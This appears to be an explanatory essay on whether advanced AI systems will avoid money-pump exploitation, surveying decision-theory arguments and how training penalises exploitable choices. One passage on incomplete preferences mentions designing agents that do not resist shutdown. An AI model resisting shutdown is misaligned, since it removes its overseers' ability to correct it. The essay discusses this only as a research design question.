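# Will Advanced AI Systems Avoid Being Exploited? How to Judge the Claim from What Is Known about Learning and Training

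## What it would mean for an AI system to avoid exploitation

A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent worse off, even though the agent's own preferences favour each trade when it is offered. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must fit together in a certain way. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, use them to support the prediction that capable systems will avoid money pumps and so will have preferences that fit together in that way.

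The simplest money pump needs three goods. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and another cent, then A for B and a third cent. The agent now holds the good it started with and is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the same three trades.

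An agent like this has a preference cycle. No set of scores could reproduce its choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The pump does not show which of the three preferences the agent should drop. Three goods can be strictly ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings would refuse at least one of the trades. The pump works only if the agent consistently wants money and regards the A it gets back as the same as the A it gave up. An agent that enjoys swapping has paid three cents for that enjoyment and, by its own standards, has lost nothing.

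"Agent" here means anything that makes choices, whether a person, a company or a program, and "preference" means only a disposition to choose. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, interprets preferences this way because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, and for that purpose it does not matter whether they have inner states that resemble wanting.

An agent can lose in the same way without an obvious cycle. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. If she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade,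 whatever oranges are worth to her.

### Two senses of exploitation

In the narrow sense, exploiting an agent means leading it through a series of trades, each acceptable to it given its preferences, that together guarantee it a loss by those same preferences. The word ordinarily covers much more, as when employers exploit workers who cannot afford to leave or fraudsters exploit people's trust. In this wide sense, exploiting an agent means taking advantage of it in any way, including through false information, pressure, superior knowledge or a strategy built to defeat it.

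People often treat evidence that an agent can be deceived or pressured as evidence that its preferences are inconsistent, and vice versa, but such evidence seldom supports both conclusions. An agent with perfectly ordered preferences will still pay a false invoice if it wants to pay its debts and believes it owes the money. If a customer invents a sad story and talks a company's chatbot into a refund, the customer has shown that the chatbot believes things too easily or gives way under pressure. This doesn't show whether the chatbot would also pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. Conversely, an agent with a preference cycle may be well informed and hard to deceive, and it may never meet a trader who knows about the cycle. It is still exploitable in the narrow sense, because a ruinous series of trades exists whether or not anyone offers it.

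### Expected utility and the four axioms

The old argument goes on from the absence of money pumps to a claim about how advanced systems decide, namely that they will act as if maximising expected utility. A small bet shows what that means. On the toss of a fair coin, an agent wins £10 if it lands heads and loses £4 if it lands tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected value of £3. But money is not what an agent ultimately cares about. Suppose that the £4 is the agent's fare home. It might then give the win a utility of 5, the loss a utility of −8, and declining the bet a utility of 0. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5, and an agent that maximises expected utility declines. In general, for an act a and the possible states of the world s,

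EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in a state (the probability that it gives to that state), and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state.

This formula follows from four conditions on preferences, which are the axioms of the theory. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. They satisfy continuity if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when the chance of C is high enough. They satisfy independence if, whenever the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any gamble between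 A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

A representation theorem connects the axioms to the formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s for gambles with known probabilities, and later theorists extended the approach to agents that rely on their own estimates. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, then there are utilities and credences such that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The agent does not have to store these numbers or calculate anything. The numbers are also not unique, because doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same.

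The theorem gives no result about agents that violate the axioms, and it does not involve trading or losses. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and found none which states that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to choose a strategy that some alternative dominates, meaning that the alternative is certain to be better. Money-pump arguments have to establish that link, one axiom at a time.

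### Where the prediction came from

Steve Omohundro (2007), whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving programs, presented the prediction at the Singularity Summit. The founders of the theory had started from axioms that they thought any rational agent would accept. Omohundro thought this was a poor basis for a forecast, because an AI system with a complicated history might not obey anybody's list of axioms. He thought a stronger argument was that breaking the axioms wastes resources. Every activity uses space, time, matter and energy, and he defined a vulnerability as something that uses up these resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. In his example, an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it wastes time and energy driving round the bay, even with no trader exploiting it.

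Omohundro argued that self-improvement gives AI systems a reason to remove their own vulnerabilities. In a speech of March 2008, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that economic competition and natural selection remove irrational behaviour only where some competitor is currently exploiting it. He argued that a system that examines its own structure would also consider weaknesses that nobody had yet found, and would have an incentive to remove them as long as the repair did not take too many resources. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) concluded more generally that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2007), which was posted in November 2007 and published the next year, made the argument famous. It described such tendencies as drives, present in any sufficiently advanced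 system unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's examples mix the two senses of exploitation. At the Singularity Summit, he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. He attributed this to a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, but wanting rivals out of one's territory is a consistent preference. The bird's problem was a false belief, and making its preferences more consistent would not have helped. He defined being exploited as losing resources with no compensating benefit by one's own values. That definition fits a fraud victim as well as an agent with cyclic preferences, although the theorem he relied on concerns only the structure of an agent's choices.

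A system that has a weakness will also not necessarily get rid of it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts his claim that agents which do not maximise expected utility are exploitable, which is more than Thornley would accept. It still finds his argument incomplete, because it does not follow that an AI system will be driven to become a maximiser.

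In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Arbital, 2015), Yudkowsky tried to close this gap without relying on a program that inspects itself. He prices the circular journey at $150, for three $50 taxi rides that end back in Berkeley. Many different processes could stop this waste. The agent may notice that it is losing money and change its behaviour. Its programmers may notice and decide not to pay for the taxis. A learning algorithm that reinforces whatever brings better results will reinforce staying put. None of these processes requires a concept of irrationality, only that the particular loss be registered as a loss. All of them are forms of optimisation pressure, meaning the work, selection and training updates that push a system towards better performance. Yudkowsky argues that if this pressure is strong and general enough, it should remove any behaviour that is plainly worse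 than some easy alternative.

The other Arbital essay extends the pump from simple goods to gambles, using the Allais paradox. In experiments, most people preferred a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference implies that U($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × U($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both. These preferences also violate independence, since the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss added to decide whether the person gets to play.

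To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects between the sure million and the 90% gamble, and a coin toss that cancels the game on heads. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, the player is in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the sure million against the 90% gamble and pays another cent to move the switch back. The player loses one cent on heads and two on tails, and would have lost nothing by leaving the switch alone. Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to losses. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but they will get back only 0.8 however the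 coin lands. Yudkowsky admits that such demonstrations are not proofs, and offers them as intuitive grounds for thinking that suitable theorems exist.

His conclusion about AI is more guarded than people usually report. Perfect consistency takes more computation than any real system has, so advanced agents will have inconsistencies. He writes on Arbital that we should expect people to be unable to predict any large one in advance, since anything simple enough for a person to foresee should also be easy enough for the agent to eliminate. He lists several ways this expectation could fail. Some inconsistencies may do an agent no damage, so removing them would never be worth the effort. Developers might produce a powerful system by putting enormous computing power into fixed algorithms and then keep it from modifying itself. And some kind of optimisation pressure might make a system highly capable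 while always overlooking one form of incoherence. For systems that owe their abilities to training, this last possibility is probably the one to worry about, and whether it occurs depends on the details of the training.

### The premise at issue

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, split the argument into three premises that can be checked separately. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Bales means systems that can carry out cognitive tasks at least roughly as well as people. Exploitability is the claim that each of the four axioms has a corresponding money pump, a way for a trader to lead any agent that violates the axiom to a guaranteed loss. Avoidance is the claim that AGI will not be exploitable in this way. Together with a representation theorem, these two premises imply that AGI will act as if maximising expected utility.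 Informativeness is the claim that knowing this would help people make useful predictions about what AGI will do.

Bales holds that the argument fails, partly because no one has found a true money pump for continuity. Informativeness is a separate problem, because an observer who can choose any utility function can fit one to any behaviour. Even the three-cent loop fits if the observer supposes that the agent likes swapping. So anyone who tests a system for exploitability has to decide beforehand what counts as getting the same good back.

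Avoidance is the premise that needs judging here. It matters even to someone who rejects the rest of the argument, because whether people can lead a system into sure losses affects how much we should rely on it or fear it. Two claims support the premise. The first is that developers will put a great deal of work into making AGI competent, and the second is that being exploitable makes a system less competent, so this work will remove it. Both claims could be true to some degree without Avoidance being true as stated, because the work could make a system much less exploitable and still leave it open to some exploitation.

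### How developers make present systems

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers start with random values and run the network on an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The network learns to continue texts by millions of writers who want different things, and this stage of training does not directly reward good trades or consistent choices. When the finished model answers a question, the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

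Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In one common form, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Human ratings are unnecessary where a program can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a piece of code or a long job with software tools, and the algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. Such training can correct only what affects the reward in situations that the model meets during training, so its effects depend heavily on the training distribution, which is the range of those situations and how often each occurs. Omohundro wrote that natural selection creates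 rationality in the situations that arise and can leave all kinds of irrationality elsewhere. In this respect, his account of evolution fits present training better than his account of self-improvement does.

### The order of the steps

The first question in judging whether an AI system will avoid exploitation is which of its preferences a trader could turn into a sure loss. An unusual preference that no series of trades can exploit creates no loss for training to correct. The second question is what the training process penalises, and whether exploitable choices ever arise during training and incur a penalty. The third is whether removing the weakness would bring a net benefit, because otherwise it may remain even if training penalises it.

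Those three questions are largely theoretical, so we have to check the answers against observation. Game-playing programs are a natural first case, because they are trained to win against opponents that punish mistakes. We can ask whether this training leaves them with nothing to exploit, even in the wide sense. With language models, we can measure whether their choices fit a single ordering, and then whether that consistency survives longer tasks and further training. A more direct test is to try to exploit a system through trades, forecasts and markets, and see whether it loses. The final step is to forecast how far the results carry over to systems more capable than those tested so far.

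## Deciding which preferences can be exploited

The three-cent loop works on an agent that treats each offer as the only one. An agent that foresees the whole series may refuse some of the trades, so whether its preferences are exploitable depends partly on what it knows. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. A pump succeeds if the agent knows all this and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

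Gustafsson, a philosopher, asks what rationality requires, whereas a forecast about AI systems concerns what they will do. He can ignore how likely an agent is to meet an exploiter, for example, because he holds that being rational can't depend on which situations you encounter. His money pumps are still a good place to start, since he covers all four axioms and states the assumptions behind each argument.

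### Cycles, with and without foresight

One of Gustafsson's examples shows how an ordinary person could end up with a preference cycle. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

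Suppose the drinker has a cup with one lump. A trader offers to swap it for a three-lump cup, then to swap that for a two-lump cup, and then to return the original cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and a penny. A drinker who considers each offer separately accepts all three, as in the three-cent loop.

A drinker with foresight can work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer one lump to two by more than a penny. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with one lump and a penny less. They prefer three lumps to that, so they would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves them with three lumps, which they prefer to one, so they accept it and get a cup they like better for free.

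Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to exploit agents who reason like this. The trader now asks for the penny first and will leave if the drinker pays. If the drinker refuses, the trader will offer two lumps for the original cup. If the drinker refuses that too, the trader will finally offer three lumps.

The drinker again reasons backwards from the final offer, which they would accept because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave them with three lumps, so they would accept it, because they prefer two lumps to three. Refusing to pay the penny would then leave them with two lumps, and they would rather have one lump and a penny less. So they pay the penny to stop themselves from making the later trades, and they keep the cup they already had, which they could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

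The same design works for a cycle of any length. If small changes in money never alter the drinker's ranking of the cups, the trader can add earlier rounds with higher fees, until the drinker pays over $1 million to keep the coffee. The design also needs weaker assumptions than an older pump that repeats rejected offers. The older pump works only if the agent trusts itself to choose sensibly even after a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption, because a drinker who pays has no more choices to make.

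Someone with these preferences can still avoid exploitation by following self-regulation, a rule proposed by Arif Ahmed, another philosopher. The rule forbids any avoidable choice that may lead to an outcome the agent would not pick if it could choose directly from everything on offer. The drinker would never pick the one-lump cup for a penny when the same cup is on offer for free, so the rule forbids paying. Gustafsson replies that refusing to pay is irrational for someone with these preferences. Ahmed answers that such people avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson dismisses this answer as irrelevant to what rationality requires, but it is relevant to predicting whether a system will lose money.

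He also has a pump for agents who follow Ahmed's rule. The drinker now holds a ticket that will give them one, two or three lumps, each with a probability of 1/3. Before the draw, they can pay the trader a penny to go away. If they don't, the trader will wait for the result and then offer, for two pence, to replace one lump with three, two with one, or three with two. The drinker will accept whichever offer comes, so refusing to pay the penny gives them an equal chance of each cup for two pence, while paying it gives them the same chances for a penny. Both results are worse than the free ticket, so the rule can't forbid either, and the drinker pays the penny.

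Strict cycles can therefore lead to a sure loss even when the agent has foresight. Transitivity also rules out patterns that contain ties. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Gustafsson uses small costs to turn these ties into strict preferences. If the agent prefers A to B by more than two pence, it prefers A less 2p to B. Because C ties with A, it prefers C less 1p to A less 2p. Because B ties with C, it prefers B to C less 1p. These three preferences form a strict cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies.

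This derivation works only if a penny is enough to break a tie. If it isn't, the agent is in much the same position as one with a preferential gap, and whether a trader can exploit it depends on the argument about completeness. That argument also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them all assume completeness, except the one for strict cycles. His case for transitivity assumes completeness, his case for independence assumes both, and his case for continuity assumes the other three axioms.

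### A pump for independence

People with the Allais preferences choose a sure $1 million over a gamble, but choose the gamble once a coin toss is added, which violates independence. A money pump can charge them to move a switch to the gamble before the toss, then charge them again to move it back if the coin lands tails. This works only on a short-sighted player, because someone who foresees paying to move the switch back has no reason to pay to move it in the first place.

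Collecting the fee first solves this problem as well. Suppose an agent with the Allais preferences holds a gamble on a coin toss. Heads gives it nothing, and tails gives it a 90% chance of $5 million, so its overall chance of $5 million is 45%. Before the toss, a trader offers to leave for $100. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer a sure $1 million in exchange for the 90% chance.

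The agent knows that it would accept the million on tails, so refusing to pay would turn its gamble into a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 45% chance of $5 million and, assuming that $100 is too little to change this, it pays the trader not to offer the million. However the coin lands, it has $100 less than if it had refused both to pay and to take the million.

*Money pumping*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an agent that satisfies independence has some protection. Suppose the agent swaps one gamble on a coin toss for another that it prefers. By independence, the new gamble must be better on heads or on tails, because a gamble that is no better on either side can't be better overall. So after at least one result of the toss, the agent is strictly better off than if it had not traded. After that result, the trader can't return the agent to its original position through trades it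 would accept, so a loss is not certain.

The agent with the Allais preferences could also avoid exploitation by resolving beforehand to keep its gamble and then doing so. But if the coin landed tails, it would have to turn down a sure million that it would by then prefer to the gamble. Such a resolution is easier to keep when the agent has no preference to override, as when its preferences are incomplete.

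### Completeness and the agent that remembers

An agent can make choices without having complete preferences, as Thornley's essay on coherence theorems explains. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. This second person has a preferential gap. To tell a gap from indifference, an observer has to improve one option slightly and see whether that decides the choice.

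An agent with a gap can lose money in a two-step trade, which the philosopher Ruth Chang described in 1997. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader offers the album for it. The agent may accept because it does not prefer the egg. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and the agent may accept again because it does not prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

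However, the agent's preferences do not force it to accept either offer. It could stop with the album, and the trader would then have exchanged one treasure for another and earned nothing. This makes the trade a poor method of exploitation, and Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would not start on it. Accepting both offers is irrational, and the mistake must be the first acceptance, because by the second offer the free egg is no longer available and the agent does not prefer the album to what it gets. A careful agent therefore refuses to enter a situation that might leave it with less and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

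He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The agent again starts with the egg, and it knows that the trader will make up to four offers, each only if it has refused the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse, because a dollar is not enough to make it prefer either option. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album and a dollar less, and could not give it anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would accept. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg less $2, and could not give it anything it prefers to the egg less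 $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Each step in this argument relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent's assessment of its options depends only on what it can still reach, regardless of what it has already turned down. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming that the agent has no memory, which seems very restrictive.

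In Thornley's reply to the pump, the agent remembers which options it has turned down and will not later choose anything it likes less than one of them. In the two-step trade, an agent that has given up the free egg for the album will not then accept the egg less $1. The policy also works against the four offers. An agent that has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2, and one that has refused the album will not later take the album less $1. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the album or the free egg. The agent likes neither of these less than the egg less $1, so it has no reason to pay.

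Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent could take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. It goes on only if there is at least one of B and C that it does not like less than A. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B, because the agent likes B less than A, and left only C, which the agent likes even less than B. By transitivity, the agent would then like C less than A too. Since both options would be worse than A, the agent would have taken A instead of going on.

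The transitivity condition matters because, without it, following the policy can require an agent to act against its preferences. The coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump could follow the same policy by refusing to pay the penny, then refusing two lumps as worse than the option they had just turned down, and then refusing three lumps as worse than two. They would keep the original cup for free, but at the last offer they would have to refuse three lumps despite preferring three lumps to one. With a gap, the agent makes no such sacrifice, because the policy only settles choices that its preferences had left open.

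Gustafsson regards letting past refusals guide a present choice as a form of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let costs they can't recover affect what they do next. This may be a good objection to calling such choices rational, but it is weaker as an argument about what an AI system will do. A program can keep a list of refused offers and rule out anything worse than an item on the list, and it will keep its dollar even if choosing this way is irrational.

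Defenders of Yudkowsky's position have argued that gaps in preferences put an agent at a disadvantage for a different reason. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. It never trades in either direction, and he saw nothing wrong with it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell retract this view and argue that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. They treat the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. The committee can do better by its existing standards if it commits in advance to more complete preferences.

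For example, suppose a committee has two members, one who cares only about mushroom pizzas and one who cares only about anchovy pizzas. A trader will offer either three mushroom pizzas for one anchovy pizza or three anchovy pizzas for one mushroom pizza, with equal probability. If each member vetoes the offer that would lose them a pizza they want, the committee refuses whichever offer comes and gains nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 pizza of the kind they want.

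The committee that refuses has missed an opportunity, but it has not suffered a sure loss. It still has the pizzas it started with, and accepting any single offer would have left one of its members worse off. No trader has made money from it. So this argument gives an agent a reason to close its gaps if it expects many such offers, but it does not show that a trader can exploit an agent that keeps them.

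The same limit applies to a later theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024). It concerns an agent that moves between states step by step and cares only about the state it ends in. Suppose the agent could reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. If staying put is the best policy wherever it starts, every state must be at least as good as every other, so the only utility function that fits gives them all the same value. The theorem shows that an observer can't always represent such an agent as wanting something in particular. But an agent that stays put ends where it began, so if it has gaps between the states, it has lost nothing by its own standards.

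Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses a set of theorems to reject the claim that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. This matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design agents that don't resist being shut down. Petersen's approach protects the agent by having it compare whole plans. If one available plan leads to the egg and another to the egg less a dollar, the agent prefers the first and so never adopts the second. It can rule out every plan that ends in a pointless payment even if it can't rank the egg and the album.

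One critic, commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, objected that choosing a whole plan at the start does not avoid a problem known as trammelling. As an agent turns down more options, a policy like Thornley's leaves it fewer permitted choices, and it may come to behave as though it had complete preferences. The critic thinks that planning at the start just makes this happen at once. If so, an agent with gaps in its preferences could still avoid sure losses, but it might lose the behaviour that made the gaps useful for shutdown.

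Bales has another reason to doubt that Thornley's result settles the matter. He takes Thornley to be asking whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales wants a model of how AGI will behave, and he suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds in that context, though he does not develop the point. One could support it by starting from his definition of preferences as dispositions to choose. An agent that reliably refuses the egg less a dollar once it has given up the free egg for the album is disposed to choose the album in that situation, so an observer could model it as having a preference there. But the same agent might choose the egg less a dollar over the album after a different series of offers. A single ranking of the goods would not predict both choices, so the observer would have to include the agent's history in the model.

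A gap in an agent's preferences can therefore be exploited if the agent judges every offer afresh, but not if it remembers what it has turned down and chooses accordingly. Finding a gap in a system's choices does not by itself show that the system is exploitable.

### Paying a penny to remove any risk

Continuity is the only axiom for which Gustafsson finds something close to a money pump rather than a full one. Bales explains why Gustafsson's construction falls short. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers £2 to £1 and £1 to death, but would rather have a certain £1 than a gamble between £2 and death, however small the chance of death.

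The agent also prefers £1.99 to £1, so it prefers a certain £1.99 to every gamble between £2 and death. If it holds such a gamble with a 10% chance of death, it will give up a penny of its possible £2 to remove the risk, which seems sensible. But it will also pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or one in a billion, even though the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the agent does not suffer a sure loss. If it had kept the gamble, it might have died, and by its own standards avoiding that risk is worth more than a penny. The agent could not have had certainty without giving up the penny, whereas in the pumps for cycles and independence it pays for something it could have had for free.

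It is also unclear that a capable system would avoid such payments. Bales imagines an AI system that is designed to promote wellbeing and assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of that outcome, however small. A swindler might therefore promise to prevent infinite suffering for £100. But the system would have to consider that the swindler is probably lying and that spending the £100 elsewhere might do more to prevent infinite suffering. Unless someone finds a better argument, violating continuity does not count as an exploitable weakness. Formal models of choice can do without continuity, and some do without completeness as well, although we can predict less about an agent's behavior from models that assume less.

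### If every behaviour fits some utility function

All these pumps assume we can recognise when an agent has the same thing as before. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem to form a cycle, but it may value a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. On this description, the apple at the end is a different good from the apple at the start, and the agent has made three purchases it wanted.

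In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. His example is a robot that just twitches. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that the idea of coherent behaviour breaks down in the real world. Actual choices happen at different times and in different circumstances, so an observer can always say that no two of them involved the same options.

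If we allowed every such distinction, no possible behaviour would count as a violation, and the prediction that advanced systems will avoid exploitation would be empty. But we need to allow some, or we would find cycles that are not there. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like a cycle, but the person thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home is therefore a different outcome for them when they turn down mountaineering than when they turn down Rome, and it makes sense for them to treat the two differently.

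Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. By this rule, cowardice may count as a difference, but the mere fact that the other option was a mountain may not. The rule is hard to apply to an AI system because we may have no firm idea what it would be reasonable for the system to care about. But we can describe the outcomes before seeing the choices. If an evaluator decides beforehand that having an apple is the same outcome at any time, the agent that pays three pence for its own apple has failed the test, and no one can excuse the payment afterwards by treating the apple at different times as different outcomes.

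Someone can still defend the dated utilities, but only by making a prediction that could turn out false. If the agent values apples above carrots at time 3, it should choose an apple over a carrot at that time even if no one has offered it trades before. An explanation that applies only to choices we have already seen can't be tested this way.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah on LessWrong, makes a similar point about prediction. It accepts that the twitching robot maximises a utility function. But a short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which movements score highest. With a chess program, asking which move would help it win is usually the easiest way to predict what it will do. On this view, the claim that a system maximises expected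 utility is meaningful when it is the most efficient way to predict the system. One commenter replied that many people find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it has goals, but they shouldn't conclude that their laptops might take over the world.

The proposal explains why utility functions made up to fit the facts are useless, but an evaluator still needs a list of outcomes to tell whether a given agent is exploitable. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can rule out some policies because they specify at the start that only the final state matters. No utility function fits those policies unless it gives every state the same value.

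### What an evaluator has to fix beforehand

The list of outcomes should specify what counts as the same good and what counts as a loss. The evaluator should check separately that the system prefers more of whatever the fees are paid in, and that it does not trade for the sake of trading when the goods are identical. The system should also be able to refuse every offer and keep its original holding. Otherwise, a final holding that it likes less may just be the best it could get.

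The evaluator must also decide how much to tell the system about the offers. If a system loses to trades that it sees one at a time, it may have cyclic preferences, or it may have lacked the information it needed to avoid the loss. Telling it the whole series in advance, including what follows each refusal, rules out the second explanation. The system may still fail to work through the steps, so it helps to test it on a problem with the same structure in which its preferences are clear. Passing the simple pump is weak evidence of consistency, because the coffee drinker with foresight passes it and still pays in the Upfront Money Pump.

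The evaluator should take the same care with memory. If each offer to a language model comes in a new conversation, the model can't follow Thornley's policy, because it has no record of what it has already turned down. It might give up the egg in one conversation and pay to get it back in the next. The same model might refuse to pay if it could see the earlier offers. Both tests are legitimate, but they apply to different ways of using the model. To look for preferential gaps, the evaluator should compare choices between the egg and the album across separate conversations, with and without an extra dollar on one side. To find out whether a trader could profit from those gaps, the evaluator should make the offers in sequence and give the system as much memory as it will have in use.

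## Working out what a training process penalises

If an agent pays three cents to end up where it started, training could remove this weakness only if the loss lowers the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward for an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task.

Suppose a developer trains a shopping agent in a simulated market. The reward is 1 for buying what the customer asked for, minus 0.01 for every cent wasted. In some episodes, a trader leads the agent round the three-cent loop before it makes the purchase, and the agent scores 0.97. When it refuses to trade, it scores 1. If it does each half the time, its average score is 0.985. The training algorithm compares each episode with this average. It makes the choices in the looping episodes less probable, because those episodes score 0.015 below the average, and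 makes refusals more probable, because they score 0.015 above it.

The algorithm makes the agent less likely to accept each of the three offers, and the loss disappears as soon as the agent reliably refuses any one of them. The agent may also learn something much narrower, such as refusing the third offer from this kind of trader, and keep the preferences that led to the loss.

Training can penalise the loss only if the whole loss falls within one episode. Suppose the developer makes each swap a separate episode and rewards the agent whenever a rater likes the new item better than the old one. Each of the three swaps could then earn full reward, because no episode contains all three.

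### Frequency times cost

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward for each input, averaged over all the inputs in training (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*). An input that seldom occurs therefore has little weight in that average.

Let f be the share of episodes in which a trader offers the loop, p the probability that the agent completes it, and c the loss if it does. The loop lowers the average reward by f × p × c. A change to the network that reduces p by a small amount Δp raises the average by f × c × Δp. So training pushes against looping in proportion to f × c, which is how often the loop is offered times the loss from completing it.

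Some invented figures show how small this can be. If the loop lowers the reward by 0.03 and comes up in one episode in 10,000, removing it gains 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.000003 per episode on average. If another change to the network would raise the success rate by one percentage point in half of all episodes, and success earns a reward of 1, that change gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, more than 1,600 times as much. In a training run of a million episodes, the agent would meet the loop about a hundred times, while updates from all the other episodes kept altering the same network.

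A small push can still remove a weakness if nothing opposes the push and training goes on long enough. Training may also remove the loop indirectly, because a network does not learn each situation separately. An agent that overpays for deliveries, buys things it already owns and renews subscriptions it never uses will lose reward in many episodes. If training teaches it a general habit of checking what it gets for its money, that habit may also protect it from a loop that never came up. The push against the loop then depends on the combined frequency of all the situations that the network handles in the same way. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects strong and general optimisation to remove any inconsistency a person could easily foresee. That expectation depends on this kind of spillover, since no developer will include every possible loop in training.

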